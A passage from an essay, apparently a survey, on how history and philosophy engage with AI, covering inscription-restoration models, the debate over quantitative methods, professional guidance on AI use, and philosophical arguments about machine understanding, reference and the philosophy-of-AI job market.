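Ithaca's list included the correct answer 78.3% of the time. If the historians chose only from the list, they picked the correct answer in about 92% of those cases, while Ithaca ranked it first in 79%. The comparison is rough because the historians worked on only some of the test inscriptions, but it suggests that their knowledge helped even after the model had narrowed the options.

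The 25% for historians alone is weak evidence of what the best epigraphers can do. The participants were two graduate students who averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or less than two and a half minutes each. Assael and colleagues say the test isn't a direct comparison between historians and machines. An epigrapher preparing an edition can spend days on a line and examine the stone. Ithaca is given only the transcription, so a historian has to judge whether a restoration fits the traces of letters, the object and the historical situation.

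The training texts also contain earlier scholars' guesses at missing text, which editors print in square brackets. Epigraphers warn against "history from square brackets", which treats those guesses as evidence. Assael and colleagues kept the bracketed text to have more training data. They argue that Ithaca only offers suggestions, and that its suggestions are no more circular than those of a scholar who learned from the same editions. That is reasonable as long as somebody evaluates each suggestion. But if editors adopt Ithaca's restorations and later models train on those editions, a guess could come to look like an established reading.

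Ithaca's dates were on average 29 years away from the ranges that historians had assigned, and the median distance was three years. However, any prediction inside the range counts as a distance of zero, so it is easy to score well on a text that historians can date only to within a century.

The team also tested Ithaca on a dispute over the dates of some Athenian decrees. Many historians had dated them by the shape of the letter sigma, believing that the three-stroke form went out of use in public documents after 446/5 BC. Others dated some of these decrees to the 420s, which changes the history of Athenian imperialism. The team removed the disputed decrees from the training data, and Ithaca then dated them to 421 BC on average, about five years from the newer dates. Its input didn't include the shapes of the letters, so its dates were a separate argument based on wording. But historians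 had already reopened the question, and in 1990 photo-enhancement and laser scanning had supported moving one decree from 458 to 418 BC.

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a successor for Latin, a model trained on over 176,000 inscriptions that also retrieves parallels for a historian to read. In a study with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, the historians did best when they had both the parallels and the predictions. Aeneas's date estimates for the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements had a small peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20, matching the two dates scholars already favoured. Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text* carries a report that Aeneas works best for places and times with many known inscriptions, which are also where historians have the most parallels of their own.

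### The dispute over statistical history

Historians have argued about computers before. In 1968 the French historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie predicted that the historian of the future would be a programmer or would not exist. Six years later, the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman published *Time on the Cross*, a statistical study of American slavery. They argued that slave plantations were efficient businesses and that slaves' material conditions were better than historians had thought.

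Fogel and Engerman took one of their figures from a Louisiana planter's diary, which records about 160 whippings in two years. They calculated an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same record meant a whipping every four and a half days. He also disputed some of their counts, but his more lasting objection was to the choice of average. Dividing by the number of workers shows how often one person was whipped, but not how often everyone on the plantation saw or heard of a whipping, which matters more for understanding how planters used fear.

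Fogel shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1993, but history departments mostly did not follow his statistical approach. In 1979 the historian Lawrence Stone described a revival of narrative among colleagues disappointed with quantification. Much statistical history moved into economics, along with part of the separate community that practised it. The study of the physicians' directory, for example, still carries the subject codes that economists put on their papers.

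### Whether counting words answers humanists' questions

Literary scholars had a similar dispute in 2019, when Nan Z. Da published "The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies" in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. Da re-examined published studies and argued that only their obvious results were solid. She blamed this partly on statistical mistakes and partly on the method, which in most of the studies was essentially counting words. She argued that word counts can't answer most of the questions literary scholars ask. For example, a count can't show whether a novel rarely mentions death because its characters are avoiding the subject.

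Defenders of the field disputed her account of particular studies. Andrew Piper also objected that she had judged a whole field from a few chosen examples, a habit that quantitative methods are supposed to correct. Others answered that some questions concern more books than anyone can read. Ted Underwood, for instance, trained models to recognize detective fiction and found that the genre had stayed recognizable for about 150 years, although some scholars had thought genres last only a generation.

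I think Da's objection is strong against studies that use counts to interpret a single work, and weaker against those that trace a pattern across thousands. The objection hardly affects transcription, which gives historians more to read. Language models raise a different problem because they can produce interpretations as well as counts. The registers of the Havana prisoners mostly record reoffending, transfers and fever. But when Sanjurjo's team asked models to write the prisoners' biographies, the drafts kept turning into stories of adversity, striving and redemption, even after the team told the models to avoid this.

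Some historians therefore reject generative AI for their research altogether. *Generative AI and the Work of History* (Heppler, 2025) argues that the technology isn't broadly useful to historians because it can't do what they do. An article on the website of the North American Conference on British Studies objects that people who think AI can do a historian's job imagine the job as turning known facts into a readable story.

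### Journals and professional guidance

Humanities computing had its own journals early on. *Maps on the basis of the Arts & Humanities Citation Index* (2009) examined 46 documents about digital humanities and found that they drew on a core of 36 journals. Most of these went back to the first decade of humanities computing, and they included the computer magazines *Byte* and *Macworld*.

It is harder to tell how much of this work now reaches general history journals. *A map of Digital Humanities research across bibliographic data sources* (2021) identified digital humanities papers by listing journals that mainly publish them, so it would miss a digital article in a general history journal. There are individual examples, such as Mujic's *Generative AI and Civil War Primary Sources* (2025), which tested AI on nineteenth-century handwriting for *Civil War History*. The *American Historical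 Review* published eight commentaries on AI in 2023, which the Royal Historical Society's *Generative AI, History and Historians, a reading guide* (2025) calls the fullest discussion available. In 2026 the journal asked for essays that treat AI as a historical phenomenon rather than as a technology "to be used or rejected", according to KNHG's *Call for Proposals American Historical Review* (2026). A count of AI papers would include such essays, even though they wouldn't show historians adopting AI.

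Historians' associations have so far said more about teaching than about research. The American Historical Association's guiding principles (2025) reject blanket bans on AI as impractical. Students may ask AI for a starter bibliography if they check every reference, but must never cite a source they haven't looked at. The principles also state that AI can't surprise historians with new arguments, but don't test this claim. In 2025 the association set up a second committee, for two years, to propose standards for research and publication (American Historical Association, *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications*). Journals have begun to write their own rules. Early American Studies' *EAS AI Policy* (2026) accepts that AI can help with data analysis and preliminary ideas, but lists verifiable research and "the human craft of writing" among the journal's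 values.

These documents recommend that historians apply their existing rules about sources to AI. None proposes a benchmark score as a standard of historical evidence.

Libraries, archives and museums are a longer-running example of how professions can share technology without merging. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, trace the convergence of these institutions to discussions of information technology in the 1970s. They cite a recent survey in which librarians, archivists and curators often worked together but didn't see their roles as similar. Some said the differences were a reason to collaborate, because they could learn more from one another.

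### What the measured shift in history may mean

Duede and colleagues found that history's AI papers moved toward computer science while its other papers moved away. One possible reason is that some of the AI papers are about building tools. The Ithaca paper's abstract, for example, describes a "deep neural network" and reports its accuracy, so the paper would pull history's AI papers toward computer science if the database labelled it as history. As in biology, researchers who only use such tools may not mention them in the abstract, so papers about building tools are probably overrepresented in the AI group.

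The other papers may have moved away from computer science partly because historians lost interest in statistics. Quantitative social history was still common in 1985, and the cultural history that became more common later shares much less vocabulary with computer science. If so, most of the movement should have happened before deep learning. Yearly figures for history could show whether it did.

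The comparison is also based on few AI papers, especially in the early years. Duede and colleagues don't report how many AI papers they found in history, but even in 2024, among arts and humanities works that report a method, fewer than 1% used AI.

Books are a bigger gap, because many historians value a book more than any article, but publication databases grew out of journal indexes and cover books unevenly. Many books and older history articles also lack the abstract that Duede and colleagues needed to classify them. The restriction to English, which removed about 17% of the abstracts, also affects history because historians often write in the language of the country they study. The measured shift therefore describes English-language publications with abstracts, mostly articles, and could miss a change in historians' books.

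## Philosophy: AI as a subject of argument

Philosophers who write about AI mostly argue about it, whereas historians who use AI mostly have it read their sources. Philosophers ask, for example, whether a machine can understand anything or deserve moral concern. These arguments began before there was much AI to use. Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence in 1950 in *Mind*, a philosophy journal.

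### From Turing to the Chinese room

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing argued that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Much of the paper answers objections, such as the claim that a machine can only do what its programmers tell it to.

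In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption behind symbolic AI that intelligence consists of following explicit rules. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that skilled people see what matters in a situation without consulting rules. A rule for deciding what is relevant would need another rule for applying it, and so on. This objection has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples.

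In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program, no matter which one, isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand a word.

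### Responsibility, explanation and moral status

PhilArchive's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the literature, still describes the subject as mainly about whether a thinking machine is possible. Many philosophers now also work on more practical questions. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning create a "responsibility gap", because neither the maker nor the owner can fairly be blamed for behavior they couldn't predict. One reply is that we hold dog owners responsible for bites they didn't foresee.

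A similar dispute is over whether doctors should rely on a diagnosis that nobody can explain. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argued that good evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

The moral status of AI is harder to settle because behaviour, the usual evidence, is unreliable. We infer that a dog is in pain from how it behaves, but a language model has learned from human descriptions of pain and could reproduce them whether or not it feels anything. Philosophers therefore turn to theories of consciousness. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information, a machine could have it, but if it depends on living tissue, today's computers can't.

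### Whether a language model's words refer to anything

A recent debate about language models shows where philosophers' standards come from. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. When the other meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

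Current language models answer such questions easily, but that doesn't refute the main argument, that nothing connects the model's words to things in the world. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen replied with an idea from Hilary Putnam. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text used to train a language model comes from such a community, and that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer to things.

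One objection is that a photocopier also reproduces words with a history, and nobody thinks it refers to elms when it copies the word "elm". The usual answer is that to refer to something, a speaker must intend to use the word as others do. The debate is then about whether a language model can have intentions.

Computer science supplies some of the evidence. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. This counts against the view that such models learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But it doesn't settle whether the models' words refer to anything, because on Putnam's account a speaker can refer to elms while knowing hardly anything about them. Philosophers judge the rival theories by whether they give sensible answers about Putnam, the octopus and the photocopier.

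Putnam published the elm example in 1975 together with a more famous thought experiment, Twin Earth. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers*, found that philosophers discussed Twin Earth most in the 1990s, so language models have given an old argument a new use. Cameron Buckner similarly uses image-recognition networks, in preprints on PhilSci Archive, to defend the empiricist view that the mind can form general ideas, such as that of a triangle, from particular examples.

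Some disputes are both conceptual and empirical. Leiter Reports' *"Artificial Intelligence" and cognate topics* links to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with a machine-learning theorist and a linguist, argue that language models already have human-level intelligence. Test results matter more in this dispute, but only once people agree on what human-level intelligence requires.

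### Papers, posts and funding

Schwitzgebel also measured how often titles, abstracts and keywords in the *Philosopher's Index* mention artificial intelligence. He divided the number of matches in each five-year period by the number of articles containing at least one of nine common words, such as "ethics" or "mind". Interest reached a small peak in the late 1980s and is now much higher than it was then. The index covers journals of all levels of prestige, so the trend could differ in the leading ones.

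The job market has changed faster. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched advertisements on PhilJobs, the main English-language site, for AI and related terms. The share that mentioned them rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. His checks suggest that any year's count could be off by 10% to 15%, so the true figure for 2025 is probably between 14% and 18%. More than half of the AI posts since 2015 have been junior.

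The share of job advertisements that mention AI can rise even when the number of AI jobs doesn't. If 40 of 400 advertisements mention AI, the share is 10%, but if the total falls to 250 and 40 still mention it, the share is 16%. Lassiter describes the reverse in 2021 and 2022, when the number of AI posts held steady but the share fell because other hiring recovered from the pandemic. The newest reports, however, describe real demand. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, counted more than a dozen philosophy departments that had announced searches for tenure-track AI specialists by mid-October.

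Donors are also paying for research. According to Weinberg's *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (2026), the foundation Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a research group that will mainly study the largest challenges from advanced AI. Longview Philanthropy is supporting a University of Toronto project on artificial consciousness and the moral status of AI systems.

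Specialist journals go back at least to 1991, when *Minds and Machines* was founded. *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg 2026) announces an annual volume and conference, along with a $10,000 manuscript prize from the Cosmos Institute. The editors encourage authors to post drafts on arXiv, a common practice in computer science, though the stated aim here is to bring philosophers into public debate.

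### Computation as a method

Some philosophers use computers to study how groups of people learn. In 2007 Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better and shares her results with her contacts. If the new treatment works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and it succeeds k times in n trials, the odds that it is the better one are multiplied by

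$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Suppose ε is 0.05 and a scientist is 55% confident in the new treatment. Four successes in ten trials lower her confidence to 45%, so she goes back to the old one. If all her colleagues started at 55% and see only this result, they stop too, and nobody discovers that she was unlucky. If fewer of them had seen it, some would have kept testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups learn more slowly but reach the truth more often. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this holds only for hard problems, for example when the treatments differ little and the samples are small. The simulation contains no machine learning, and philosophers have long asked how science should be organized.

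Other philosophers analyse their own literature. Brian Weatherson applied a topic model to twelve leading journals. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. One topic, the methodology of science, became less common in the later twentieth century. *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020) points out that philosophers may have lost interest in science, or they may have turned from science in general to particular sciences such as biology. The model's results fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires reading the articles.

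Michael Prinzing used a language model to examine the citations in 38,442 articles from 21 philosophy journals. Daily Nous' *Philosophy: More Empirical Than Ever* reports that the share of articles citing any empirical source rose from under 10% in the early 1970s to over 50% by the 2020s. Philosophy was therefore changing how it used evidence long before language models, and it was moving toward the empirical sciences generally rather than computer science.

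The most ambitious proposals would have AI do the arguing. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to formalize published theories and search for counterexamples on a scale no person could manage. He thinks this will make philosophy "capital-intensive", because better results will require more computing. He acknowledges that AI has no well-documented cases of solving a philosophical problem. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that records the premises of each argument and the objections to it, and uses the proof checker Lean on arguments it has formalized.

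Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. For example, it could confirm that if only conscious beings have moral status and language models aren't conscious, then language models have no moral status. But philosophers disagree about both premises. Strohmaier expects the quickest progress in areas that allow more checking, such as decision theory and formal epistemology. If philosophers moved to those areas because machines can check the answers, their choice of problems would become more like that of computer scientists.

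Philosophers may resist. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of 16 philosophers. As the participants became familiar with generative AI and recognized its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have worked out more clearly what philosophy requires, or raised the standard to exclude AI.

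Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) that 12% of philosophy papers published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an open-source detector on 11,957 papers and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of those from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The estimate includes papers that philosophers wrote themselves and then had AI translate or polish, so it doesn't measure how many arguments AI produced.

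### Why philosophy's AI papers moved

Duede and colleagues found that between 1985 and 2023, philosophy's AI papers became less similar to those of computer science and 3.1% more similar to other philosophy papers. Philosophy may have absorbed the subject, or computer scientists may have abandoned questions about logic and the mind that they had shared with philosophers.

There is good evidence that computer science moved away from philosophy. Frank and colleagues found that AI researchers used to cite philosophy heavily but no longer do. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) shows that in the 1980s, journals such as *AI Magazine* had citation patterns related to those of philosophy journals. AI journals then formed a separate group between about 1986 and 1988. The comparison by Duede and colleagues therefore starts just before the split.

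Their own figures support this. In each of philosophy, history, linguistics and mathematics, papers that don't engage with AI also became 9% to 10% less similar to computer science's AI papers. A change in computer science is a simpler explanation than four such different fields all moving away by similar amounts for separate reasons.

That change can't explain why philosophy's AI papers moved closer to its other papers, since that comparison doesn't involve computer science. Absorption could explain it, perhaps because philosophers began to write less about logic programs and more about ethics. But the shift is small enough to be an artefact of how few AI papers philosophers published in 1985. If there were only 16 that year, and two philosophy papers on AI typically have a similarity of 0.5, the later growth in numbers would by itself raise the measured similarity to philosophy's other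 papers by about 3%. The same bias would make the movement away from computer science look smaller than it was, so that result is more secure.

Seth Lazar, the executive editor of the new Oxford series, also gives a reason to doubt full absorption. He writes that outside logic and the philosophy of mind, work on AI "has often sat on the margins of the discipline". One could test the two readings by comparing philosophers' recent AI papers with computer science papers from 1985 and from today. If the philosophers' papers are much more like the 1985 ones, then most of the change happened in computer science.

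### Whether money and jobs direct attention

Philosophers could keep their methods and still choose their subjects according to where the jobs are. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told Palmer that he had never seen one area so dominate hiring. He said that departments struggle to get posts approved and that administrators are excited about AI. When the news site Daily Nous republished Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, one reader advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in their publications. Another worried that people hired now will train students in the same specialty, so even a short boom would shape research for decades.

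Inexperienced specialists are another risk. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026) predicts many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise in the area. Lassiter adds that the advertisements seldom ask for knowledge of historical or non-analytic traditions, although philosophers such as Heidegger and Hannah Arendt wrote extensively about technology.

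On the other side, Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, thinks much of the activity is "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI reaches the size of other applied areas such as bioethics. Students also want the courses, and a subject that affects so many people deserves attention whether or not anyone funds it. The new money may add posts rather than divert them, since it allowed Thurow's department to make its first tenure-track appointment in years. But the money doesn't protect philosophy everywhere. Weinberg (2026), in *Wichita State to Eliminate Philosophy Major*, reports that the university will close its programme in 2027 despite a year of news stories about technology companies seeking philosophers. Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, doubts that those companies offer a new career path on the scale the stories suggest.

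Job descriptions suggest that departments still want philosophers first. LSE's *Open Position* (2025) required expertise in an area of philosophy, such as the philosophy of law, and research with a substantial connection to AI. An advertisement on PhilJobs listed the philosophy of language as the area of expertise, with logic as a second area. A philosopher of language could qualify by writing about whether a chatbot's words refer to anything, without having trained a model.
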